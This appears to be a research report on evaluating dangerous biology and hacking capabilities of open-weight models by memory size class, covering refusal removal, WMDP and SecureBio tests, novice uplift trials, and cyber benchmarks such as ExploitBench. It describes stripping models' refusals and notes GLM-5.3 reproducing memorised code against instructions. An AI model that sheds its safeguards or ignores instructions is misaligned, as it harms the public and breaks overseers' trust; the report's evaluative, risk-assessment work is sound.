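A model can fail a test because it doesn't know the answer or because it won't give it. With open weights only the first kind of failure is reliable, since people can remove a model's refusals. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured the two separately and multiplied them:

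effective dangerous capability = share of knowledge questions answered correctly × share of harmful requests answered

They tested knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless, so models seldom refuse them. The toolkit also takes the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's answer, which gives a result even when the model would have refused. They tested willingness with a separate set of openly harmful requests they wrote, counting how many each model answered.

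The study covered Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. Most Llama models answered fewer than 5% of the harmful biology requests with safeguards in place, but up to 95% once the safeguards were removed. Accuracy on the biology questions ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. The combined measure, compliance multiplied by accuracy, therefore stayed below 0.05 for all but one of the original Llama models, but rose with model size after the safeguards were removed. At 95% compliance, it would be 0.52 for the smallest Llama model and 0.81 for the largest.

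The raw scores probably understate how much size matters, because guessing among four answers earns 25%. Measured from that baseline, the smallest Llama is 40% of the way to a perfect score and the largest is twice as far, at 80%.

Dombrowski and colleagues also found that one way of removing refusals made ordinary answers noticeably worse, especially in small models, while another did almost no harm. Testers of altered models have to check for this damage, or they may mistake it for a lack of ability. They should also keep the altered models private, as OpenAI did.

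Tests of willingness are still useful for models that people reach through a company's website. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes one from SecureBio, with 398 high-risk biology prompts that a model should refuse for general users and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Reflection AI ran the test on 13 open models. Meta's Muse Glimmer, the only small model among them, refused 77% of the high-risk prompts, more than any other, while ten of the 13 refused fewer than 36%. Muse Glimmer's result doesn't apply to a copy that someone runs at home with its refusals removed.

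A willingness test also doesn't measure how good the answers are. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but noted that the test did not measure accuracy. Refusals also poorly predicted how risky a model's protein designs were in one study cited by the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

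### Tests with room at the top

The Safety Gap Toolkit's results are now mainly of historical interest, and so is WMDP as a way of ranking strong models. Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a laptop, scores 86.5% on the biology questions, about the same as the 405-billion-parameter Llama did. Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, scores only 89.1%. Harder tests show larger gaps, so these scores are probably close because WMDP has too few hard questions, not because the models know almost equally much. The WMDP questions have also been public since 2024, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that scores can rise simply because similar questions were in the training data.

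SecureBio's tests leave more room for scores to rise. Each question in its Virology Capabilities Test, Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and Molecular Biology Capabilities Test offers four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every correct statement and no wrong ones. A random guess has a one in 16 chance of being right with four statements and a one in 1,024 chance with ten. The questions cover practical laboratory problems, and experts score only 22 to 33%.

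Models can reach the maximum score just as quickly on tasks in which they work on their own with software tools. In one SecureBio task, a model must plan how to divide a DNA sequence into pieces for later assembly. Three of Reflection AI's 13 models succeeded on every attempt, and 11 solved all ten problems at least once. A harder task, on evading DNA order screening, still separated the models well, with a top score of 46%.

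The SecureBio tests are short, which limits their precision. The human pathogen test has 100 questions, and Meta gives margins of about 8 points either way for its scores. The top five models in Reflection AI's results were within one point of each other on this test, which is too close to rank them.

### Equal conditions for every model

Small differences in set-up can change scores by more than the gap between two models. CAISI used a special prompt from GLM-5.2's developer for its mathematics tests because scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. Meta found that its 32-billion-parameter Code World Model did best in biology with no system prompt. In Reflection AI's tests, some models copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, and the scoring software treated those answers as missing until the testers corrected for it.

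To treat models equally, testers should therefore put the same amount of effort into each, trying several prompts and keeping the best, rather than use identical prompts for all. Token budgets are easier to equalise. Both Meta and Reflection AI allowed up to 65,536 tokens per response. At the recommended minimum speed of 5 tokens per second, a response of that length takes about three and a half hours.

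Testers should run each test with and without tools, because a good tool can hide differences between models. When Meta gave models a tool for searching scientific papers, they scored much higher on questions about the literature. Search may help a small model more than a large one, because a small model has less room to store facts.

A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. On the DNA-screening task, Reflection AI's Beam averaged 28% per attempt, but 52% when only the best of three attempts counted. The higher figure is realistic when a user can check the results on a computer, but the average is a better guide when checking takes weeks of laboratory work.

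Finally, testers should use the file that people run. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 at 8 bits per parameter and reproduced the developer's scores on two tests. It chose that version because the developer appeared to serve it to users. The file for a laptop model will usually be smaller still. Meta's card for Muse Glimmer, reproduced on Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, reports an average loss across 15 common benchmarks of 0.2% for the compressed version meant for 32 GB of memory and 1% for the one meant for 24 GB. These results are encouraging, but a small average loss can hide a larger one in a single subject such as biology.

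### The 2026 results for small models

Few public biology results from 2026 cover models under 40 billion parameters. The best set comes from Meta's card for Muse Glimmer, which it released on 10 August, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The card compares three models that fit the 32 GB class at about 4 bits per parameter, and includes Kimi K3 as a large reference model. The expert scores in the table are from SecureBio's tests, as reported earlier by Meta.

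| Test | Human experts | Muse Glimmer 30B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 22% | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| Human pathogens | 31% | 52.3% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Molecular biology | 33% | 41.5% | 50.6% | 45.9% | 58.9% |
| Errors in procedures (ProtocolQA) | – | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |
| WMDP biology | – | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |

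All three small models beat the experts on all three SecureBio tests. The experts answered questions in their own fields, so their low scores reflect how hard the questions are. The best small model trails Kimi K3 by 4.5 points in virology, 5.6 on human pathogens and 8.3 in molecular biology. The first two gaps are within the margins Meta gives for tests of this length. So on written biology questions, the best models for a 32 GB machine are now fairly close to one of the best open models of any size.

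Gemma 4 31B also scored 3 to 6 points higher on these tests than gpt-oss-120b did in Meta's earlier report. The difference could be chance, but it suggests that a model running on a 32 GB machine can now do at least as well as the released version of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI examined carefully in 2025. There is no similar comparison for the retrained version, because nobody appears to have published a worst-case test of any of the three small models.

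The figures look reliable for what they measure. Reflection AI tested Kimi K3 separately and got results within 3 points of Meta's on all three SecureBio tests. It also tested Muse Glimmer, and all 13 of its models scored at least 43% in molecular biology and 48% on human pathogens.

Models in the same size class can differ widely, though. Meta's Code World Model has 32 billion parameters and scored only 24% in virology, 31% on human pathogens and 33% in molecular biology, about level with the experts. It is a coding model, and anyone who had tested it alone would have badly underestimated its class. Even among the three models in the table, different models lead on different tests. Assessing a class therefore requires testing several of its strongest models.

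Meta concluded that Muse Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats, because it is about as capable as rivals of the same size and weaker than larger open models. The comparison with rivals is fair, but the one with larger models is much less convincing, because most people can't run a larger model like Kimi K3 at home.

No 2026 biology scores seem to be public for any model below 27 billion parameters, so nothing is known about the 8 GB class and very little about the 16 GB class. The newest leading small models, such as Qwen4 35B A3B, do not seem to have public scores either.

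### From written answers to laboratory work

Written tests may be weak evidence of whether a model helps a person do something. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) came closer to measuring this by giving novices help from AI models on several of the same tests. Ten people from non-scientific fields answered the written questions, and 47 with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did the computer tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports a 4.16-fold gain for novices on this kind of work. However, a novice who copies a model's answer to a written question will score about as well as the model, so the result may largely be another measurement of the models themselves.

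Results from laboratory work are very different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far, in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Participants worked alone with a harmless virus on a series of tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

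In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It also got further through most of the individual steps. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

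The gap between the tests and the laboratory probably has several causes. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

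The trial doesn't rule out a benefit from AI help, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Newer models may also help more, and people with some training may gain more than beginners because they can spot a bad answer.

The trial used closed models, but it may be a rough guide to what small open models can do now. The same review reports that a frontier model scored 43.8% on troubleshooting questions, against 22.1% for experts. Both scores come from a 2025 run of the virology test, on which Gemma 4 31B now scores 43.5%. The older run included questions with images, so the scores are only roughly comparable. If the comparison holds, a novice with a good laptop can now get about as much written virology help as the trial's participants had in 2025. That help made little measurable difference to the trial's final result.

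### Small gains and many users

One reply is that a small gain can still matter if enough people have access to it. The expected number of successful attacks is roughly:

people who try × chance of success without AI × gain from AI

Suppose 1,000 people tried, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. On average one would succeed, or 1.4 with the gain Hong and colleagues estimated. That increase would be modest for most crimes but terrible if success meant a pandemic. Open models on ordinary computers give the gain to everyone who tries, without any monitoring, and might also encourage more people to try.

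The weak point of this argument is its middle term. If a beginner's chance of success is practically zero, multiplying it by 1.4 leaves it practically zero. The trial gave its participants a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Gains on separate steps also may not multiply. Three independent steps with a gain of 1.4 each would give a combined gain of 2.7, but the trial's estimate for completing all three core tasks was 1.32.

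Average scores can also hide the few people who get furthest, who matter most when judging risk. Reflection AI gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to plan, on paper only, the reconstruction of a past pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero, but one person using Kimi scored 56, about 85% of the Kimi group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't establish that, because it had no group working without AI, and ten people per model are too few to tell whether the high score came from the model, the person or luck. If even one beginner in 20 can get that far on paper, low scores among the other 19 are not very reassuring.

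To settle the question, testers would need to run a much larger trial that includes a control group without AI and uses models whose refusals they have removed. Nobody appears to have run even a small trial with a model that fits on a laptop.

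## Hacking ability by model size

Tests of hacking can be more realistic than tests of biology, because testers can build a copy of a company network, let a model attack it and see how far it gets without harming anyone. To hack a program, an attacker has to find a flaw, check that it is real, and write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner never intended. Many attacks then have to move through several machines to reach their target. A model can do one of these steps well and fail at the next, so each size class should be assessed by which steps its models can do.

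Most of the careful public tests cover the largest open models. Hardly anyone can run these models at home, but this section starts with them because they show the most that any open model can do.

### The British and American tests of GLM-5.2

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It covered two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

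AISI gave the models 70 narrow tasks that each test a single skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Someone with a technical background but little security knowledge could typically solve 18 of them. Another 25 suit people with one to three years' experience, 19 suit those with three to ten, and 8 need an expert with ten years or more. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which is four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which is five months older.

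AISI's longer test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

From these results, AISI estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek's result on the network doesn't fit that range. Its V4-Pro model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new. The 4 to 7 months is therefore best read as the lag of the best open model.

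AISI gives less weight to the network results because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or just loses track during a long task. The open models might have done somewhat better with more elicitation, which AISI did not attempt.

The models differed more in price than in ability. At the developers' list prices, a full network run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. Comparisons at equal token budgets don't show these price differences. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 runs with V4-Pro. The extra runs would help a lot if the model sometimes succeeds, but not if it always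 stalls at the same step.

CAISI, the American counterpart, also judged GLM-5.2 to be about level with Opus 4.6. It combined several tests using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, based on which models solved which tasks. On CAISI's scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise its success rate on a set of equally hard tasks from 50% to about 91%.

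The separate scores were less even, with GLM-5.2 much closer to Opus 4.8 on puzzles than on exploits. CTF-Archive is a set of difficult hacking puzzles. GLM-5.2 solved 39% of the hardest ones, compared with 48% for Opus 4.8 and 71% for GPT-5.5. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages, and scores how powerful an exploit it can build from each. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, Opus 4.8 38%, GPT-5.5 41% and Claude Mythos Preview 57%. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused any of ten exploit-writing tasks.

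Both assessments found GLM-5.2 comparable to closed models released before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. As AISI also points out, a four-month lag behind Opus 4.6 doesn't mean that open models would match Mythos Preview four months after its release.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The next open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, did better, though not on the most serious kind of exploit. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The highest level on that test is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the target run any program. Kimi K3 reached it for none of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models reached it for 20 on average.

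In the simulated network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models had done so six and seven times in ten. That one success shows that an open model can take over a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone gives it a way in. However, the simulation has no defenders and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms.

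Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company at first gave access only to selected security partners and delayed releasing the weights to finish its safety work. Axios reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. CyberGym tests whether a model can crash a program using a described flaw. The score is less impressive than it sounds because the test was already too easy by June to separate the best models, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

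Scores on ExploitBench can still rise. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. The joint British and American assessment had put GLM-5.2 at 24%, so Z.ai's testing method doesn't seem to inflate the results. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at writing exploit code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

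GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 share the same base model. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (Abdullahi) reports that it has roughly 700 billion parameters. Z.ai therefore more than doubled the score through further training, without making the model larger. Size can't have been holding GLM-5.2 back, and it may not be holding back much smaller models either.

The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks with several dependent stages. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result so far for an open model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Since it never completed the other ten, its average success rate per attempt was at most 23%. On the same benchmark, Epoch AI lists per-attempt rates of 29% for Mythos Preview and 17% for Opus 4.8. If the scenarios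 were the same, GLM-5.3 was still behind Mythos Preview at long attacks.

Irregular also found a problem with many tests of this kind. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Sometimes this code only supported what the model had already worked out, but sometimes it provided an early clue. A model that remembers the clean version of a program can spot a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. A flaw that has been in a program for years usually has no clean version to remember, so these tests probably overstate how well a model finds previously unknown flaws. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when Irregular told it not to.

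The evidence that GLM-5.3 can write exploits is stronger, because a working exploit is hard to produce by luck. Open-source projects often publish a security fix in their code before users receive the update, and the fix can reveal the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Anthropic's analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), also found that the model could build complete exploits unaided. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had argued for restricting models like this, but its finding agrees with those of researchers who have less stake in the result.

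### How long is the lag?

Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, as measured by Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI. The index combined about fifteen benchmarks when Epoch introduced it. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model writes exploits, so the lag is mainly in exploitation.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the gap as six to seven months back from late October, which would make GLM-5.3 about equal to the best closed models of April, when Mythos Preview came out. Counting back from Z.ai's announcement in August would instead make it about equal to those of January or February. April fits the other results better, because GLM-5.2 was already level with a February model and GLM-5.3's 54.4% on ExploitBench is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for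 Mythos Preview.

The figures from AISI and Epoch AI suggest that open models trail by more in hacking than in general ability. The figures overlap, so they don't show that the lag grew between July and October. In early December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on general ability. That model is newer than GLM-5.3, however, and nobody seems to have published an independent hacking test of it yet.

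These lags all describe models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, so they don't apply to models that can run on a laptop. Nobody appears to have published a run of The Last Ones or ExploitBench with a model under 40 billion parameters. The evidence on small models comes from much less formal tests.

### Eight models and one FreeBSD flaw

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, its main example was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on many servers. Mythos Preview had found the flaw and written a working exploit for it without human help. Within two days, the security startup AISLE replied that small models could detect the same flaw. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, describes giving eight models the faulty function and asking each to assess the code's security. All eight identified the flaw and rated it serious.

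The smallest of the eight models was gpt-oss-20b. Fort calls it a 3.6-billion-parameter model, but that counts only active parameters, and running it with all its weights requires a 16 GB machine rather than a phone. The eight also included DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, and a closed Google model. Only four are open models that fit the consumer and laptop classes: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 32B, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b.

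Other tasks gave very different rankings. On a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, gpt-oss-120b explained the whole problem and proposed nearly the same fix the developers used, while Qwen3 32B called the code secure. On a short program that looked dangerous but was harmless, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 32B were right, while gpt-oss-120b and many leading closed models were wrong. Fort calls this near-inverse scaling, meaning smaller models did better. But the test was one simple exercise from a well-known collection that the models had probably seen in training, so it is very weak evidence about the effect of size.

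Critics had good reasons to doubt the comparison with Mythos Preview. AISLE picked one function out of millions of lines of code, which gave the models an easier task than finding it themselves. AISLE also told them where the function's input came from, and Fort concedes that the prompt probably encouraged them to look for flaws.

The most damaging objection came from a reader, Chase Brower, who gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired version of the function and found that it still reported a flaw. AISLE then ran six of the models three times each on the flawed and repaired versions. gpt-oss-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 reported a flaw every time, so their answers could not show whether the function was flawed. Only gpt-oss-120b was right in all six runs.

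Exploiting a flaw also takes much more than recognising it. AISLE told the models which of the system's defences wouldn't block an attack, then asked how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw. The models gave plausible outlines, but none found the method Mythos Preview had used to overcome the main obstacle, and AISLE didn't run any of their alternatives. Fort acknowledges that the experiments don't show that open models can find and exploit the flaw from start to finish.

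Epoch AI's review of the evidence partly supports both sides. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Its advantage in finding flaws was much less certain, since Anthropic's partners were also spending far more on the search. The developers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. So AISLE was probably right that AI tools could find flaws effectively before Mythos Preview, but the earlier scanners weren't necessarily small models.

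Finding flaws and exploiting them are connected skills. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms partly because it can check whether a suspected flaw is real by trying to exploit it. A small model that can't write the exploit can't check its guesses this way.

### From one function to a whole operating system

AISLE answered the complaint about isolated code with a simple scanner that reads every file in a program. For each file, one model call describes what the code does and a second looks for flaws. The model then challenges each suspected flaw over several more rounds and can search the rest of the code for evidence. In *System Over Model*, Fort reports results for the 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw. The scanner got no hint about which function to look at.

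The table compares the earlier test with this one. Each cell gives the number of correct answers in three runs.

| Model | Memory class | Function alone, with flaw | Function alone, repaired | Whole file, with flaw | Whole file, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 16 GB | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 GB | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 128 GB | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The change for gpt-oss-20b is the best evidence for AISLE's argument that the system around a model matters more than the model. With the extra checks, it missed the flaw once but stopped raising false alarms about the repaired code. Three runs on a single file are a very small sample, but going from no correct answers to three is hard to dismiss. The 32 GB model did worse than the 16 GB one, though both are old, and newer models of the same size might do much better.

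AISLE then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel (the core of the operating system), which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. The scan took ten hours and produced hundreds of suspected flaws. Staff used AI coding assistants to help examine the 30 to 40 that the scanner rated highest. Some were real, including one that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed and began adding a fix for, and a memory error about 26 years old that AISLE reported to FreeBSD's security team. The whole project, including a scan of OpenBSD and all the model comparisons, cost under $100 in model fees.

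The scan that found new flaws in FreeBSD used GPT-5.4-nano, a small closed model from OpenAI, not a laptop model. AISLE tried the open models only afterwards, on the file already known to contain the 26-year-old flaw. gpt-oss-20b found the flaw in all three runs, Qwen3 32B in two of three, and gpt-oss-120b in all four, so an open model could probably have discovered it too.

Fort doesn't say how many of the 30 to 40 reviewed findings were false, or what was in the hundreds that nobody reviewed. The scanner's prompts target memory errors in C and C++ programs, the type of mistake in the FreeBSD example. The scanner worked reliably on only a handful of 15 flaws that AISLE had previously found in the encryption library OpenSSL. Fort expects it to miss most of AISLE's more complex findings.

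AISLE sells a system that finds and fixes flaws and can use many different models, so it benefits if customers believe that the system matters more than the model. It also published the models' full answers and the scanner's code, which lets others check the work, and it reported Brower's result, which counted against it. The narrow claim that some small models can recognise some serious flaws looks well supported. But AISLE never compared cheap models scanning everything with a much better model on the same code and with the same budget, so the claim that they can replace it does not look well supported.

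### Ten unpublished flaws

A test by Lebovic in April 2026 came closer to a real attack. It used ten unpublished flaws, so the models couldn't have memorised them, and they had to carry out the attacks instead of commenting on code. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, which fits the 32 GB class, did better than the previous generation's 397-billion-parameter model. If that holds up, one generation of improvement made up for a more than elevenfold difference in size.

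Lebovic's result may not hold up, because each model had only one run per scenario. If two models each had a 30% chance of solving any given scenario, their totals over ten scenarios with one run each would still differ by two or more successes nearly half the time. The result is a good reason to repeat the test with many more runs, but it is weak evidence for the exact ranking.

Later results on the same benchmark show that newer, larger models don't always do clearly better. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which fits on a 128 GB laptop only when heavily compressed, worked well on its own but didn't achieve a full exploit in any scenario, according to *DeepSeek v4 thinks different*. The larger V4 Pro did not clearly raise the best open score by itself, but it did when combined with GLM-5.1, another open model. An attacker can also combine models, so the best single-model score in a size class can understate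 what models in that class can do together.

### Does hacking ability peak at a middle size?

Tan and colleagues propose a "condensing law", under which performance on security tasks rises with model size, peaks at a middle size and then falls. If this is true, laptop models might already be close to the best size for hacking, and it would be little reassurance that the largest models don't fit on a laptop.

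The evidence is too weak for that. Tan and colleagues had only twelve models, and models of different sizes usually also differ in age, developer and training. A recent 30-billion-parameter model may beat an older one ten times its size because it is newer, and without a correction for age, larger size would appear to hurt performance. They also assumed that performance is a product of separate terms. When one term grows with size and another shrinks, their product will often peak at an intermediate size, so the shape of the curve may come from the formula more than from the data.

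Comparing models from the same family avoids some of these problems. In AISLE's tests of the two gpt-oss models, the larger one did better on the OpenBSD flaw and at recognising repaired code, while the smaller one did better on the harmless program. These results don't suggest a peak at the size of a laptop model, though two models can't rule out a peak at some larger size. A proper test would need five or six sizes from one family, trained in the same way, with many runs of each.

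### What a private machine can do

Models in the 16 GB class can recognise a serious flaw when someone has already picked out the code that contains it. They can probably also search a large program, if the user has a scanner like AISLE's and the patience to sort through false alarms. AISLE's scanner took about a minute per file. At that pace, a home computer checking one file at a time would need 24 days for the FreeBSD kernel, which is slow but within anyone's means. The models are less dependable at telling real flaws from false ones. Of the open models that AISLE tried on both the faulty and the repaired FreeBSD code, only gpt-oss-120b, which needs a 128 GB machine, made no mistakes on either version, and even that model got the harmless program wrong.

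There is little public evidence that small models can write exploits. Lebovic's test suggests that a 32 GB machine can run a model with some ability to attack web applications. In public results, only very large models have succeeded against harder targets, such as browsers, and even Kimi K3 never achieved full control on ExploitBench. Only very large models have publicly completed long attacks through a network, too. No model from the 8 to 128 GB classes has done so, but hardly anyone has tried this with them, so the lack of results is weak evidence that they can't.

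The $9,500 desktop with 256 GB can run GLM-5.2 at about 21.6 tokens per second, but only with extreme compression. A run would take less time than AISI's 100-million-token limit suggests, because most of those tokens are text that the model rereads. AISI paid $85 per run, which at Opus 4.6's price of $25 per million tokens written could have bought at most 3.4 million written tokens. The desktop would take just under two days to write that many, plus the time for reading. The Firefox exploits cost about 22 times as much as AISI's estimate for a GLM-5.2 network run, so on the same machine each could take a month or more.

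We don't know whether the compressed model would still succeed. Small errors can add up over a long attack, and the published tests used versions far too large for this machine. GLM-5.3 Flash fits on it at 4 bits with much less damage from compression, but the results for GLM-5.3 come from the full model and may not carry over. Testing GLM-5.3 Flash at 4 bits on ExploitBench and The Last Ones would be the most useful next step for finding out how close private hardware is to running models with serious hacking ability, followed by testing the best models for 32 GB.

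## Measuring how fast capability rises within a class

To measure how fast a size class is improving, researchers need results on the same test from several dates, and hardly any such series exist for dangerous capabilities. The long series come from general tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. These provide the best available evidence of how quickly capabilities reach small machines, but the estimated rate can vary widely with the test and the method.

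### A class-score curve for 7 to 9 billion parameters

Epoch AI's study of models that run on a gaming graphics card includes enough scores, sizes and release dates to draw both kinds of curve by hand. The table lists the study's models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that have a score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions with four possible answers each. MMLU-Pro is a broader exam with up to ten possible answers per question.

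| Model | Release | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | October 2023 | 18% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 30% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 26% | 48% |
| EXAONE Deep 7.8B | March 2025 | 62.6% | – |
| Qwen3 8B, distilled from DeepSeek R1 | May 2025 | 61% | 74% |
| MiMo 7B | June 2025 | 60.6% | 58.6% |
| Hunyuan 7B | August 2025 | 60.1% | 57.8% |

Someone who picked one well-known model from each year might choose Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and the distilled Qwen3 8B. Their GPQA scores of 18%, 26% and 61% suggest a gain of about 26 points a year.

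The class-score curve looks different because it records the best score so far. Llama 3.1 8B doesn't appear on it because Llama 3 8B had scored higher three months earlier. The curve is at 18% from October 2023, 30% from April 2024 and 62.6% from March 2025, and stays there until the data end in August. LG, the model's developer, probably reported the 62.6% itself, since the model has no score on Artificial Analysis' index. Epoch notes that developers' own results tend to be slightly high. Without that score, the jump comes two months later.

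Guessing gives 25% on GPQA. Mistral 7B scored below that, probably because it often failed to answer in the required format, and Llama 3.1 8B did no better than chance. With 198 questions, the margin of error at this level is about 6 points either way, so even Llama 3 8B's 30% could be luck. On a scale where guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 100, the distilled Qwen3 8B scores 48. After a long period with almost no measurable ability, the class therefore rose to nearly half marks on this scale in less than a year.

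Small models were improving during that period, though. On MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives about 10%, the best score in the class rose from 25% to 41%, 48% and then 74%. GPQA was too hard to show the early gains. Hazard tests are often very hard too, so a class that scores at chance level for two years may be getting steadily closer to the point where its scores rise quickly.

The 2025 models are also reasoning models, unlike Mistral 7B and the two Llama models, so part of the jump came from using more compute per answer.

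### A required-size curve from the same data

A required-size curve shows how the size of the smallest model that reaches a fixed score changes over time. Among models that Artificial Analysis also scored, a 33-billion-parameter model reached 60% on GPQA in January 2025, Qwen3 14B in April and the distilled Qwen3 8B in May, so the required size fell fourfold in four months.

The model size needed to score 70% on MMLU-Pro fell about fourfold in eight months. Qwen2.5 32B reached that score in September 2024, followed by Microsoft's 15-billion-parameter Phi-4 in December and the distilled Qwen3 8B in May 2025.

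Annualized, the GPQA figures imply a 56-fold fall and the MMLU-Pro figures a sevenfold fall. Each rate is based on only three models, and the GPQA period begins just after developers learned to train reasoning models. The fall is often fast at first when a new technique has just made a score achievable, as developers apply the technique to one model size after another. The 56-fold rate is therefore unlikely to last.

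### How far models on a gaming card trail the frontier

A class's lag is the time it takes to match the best models of any kind. OpenAI's closed model o1 scored 75% on GPQA in December 2024, and LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% in July 2025. The one-point difference is well within the margin of error, so the lag was a little over seven months.

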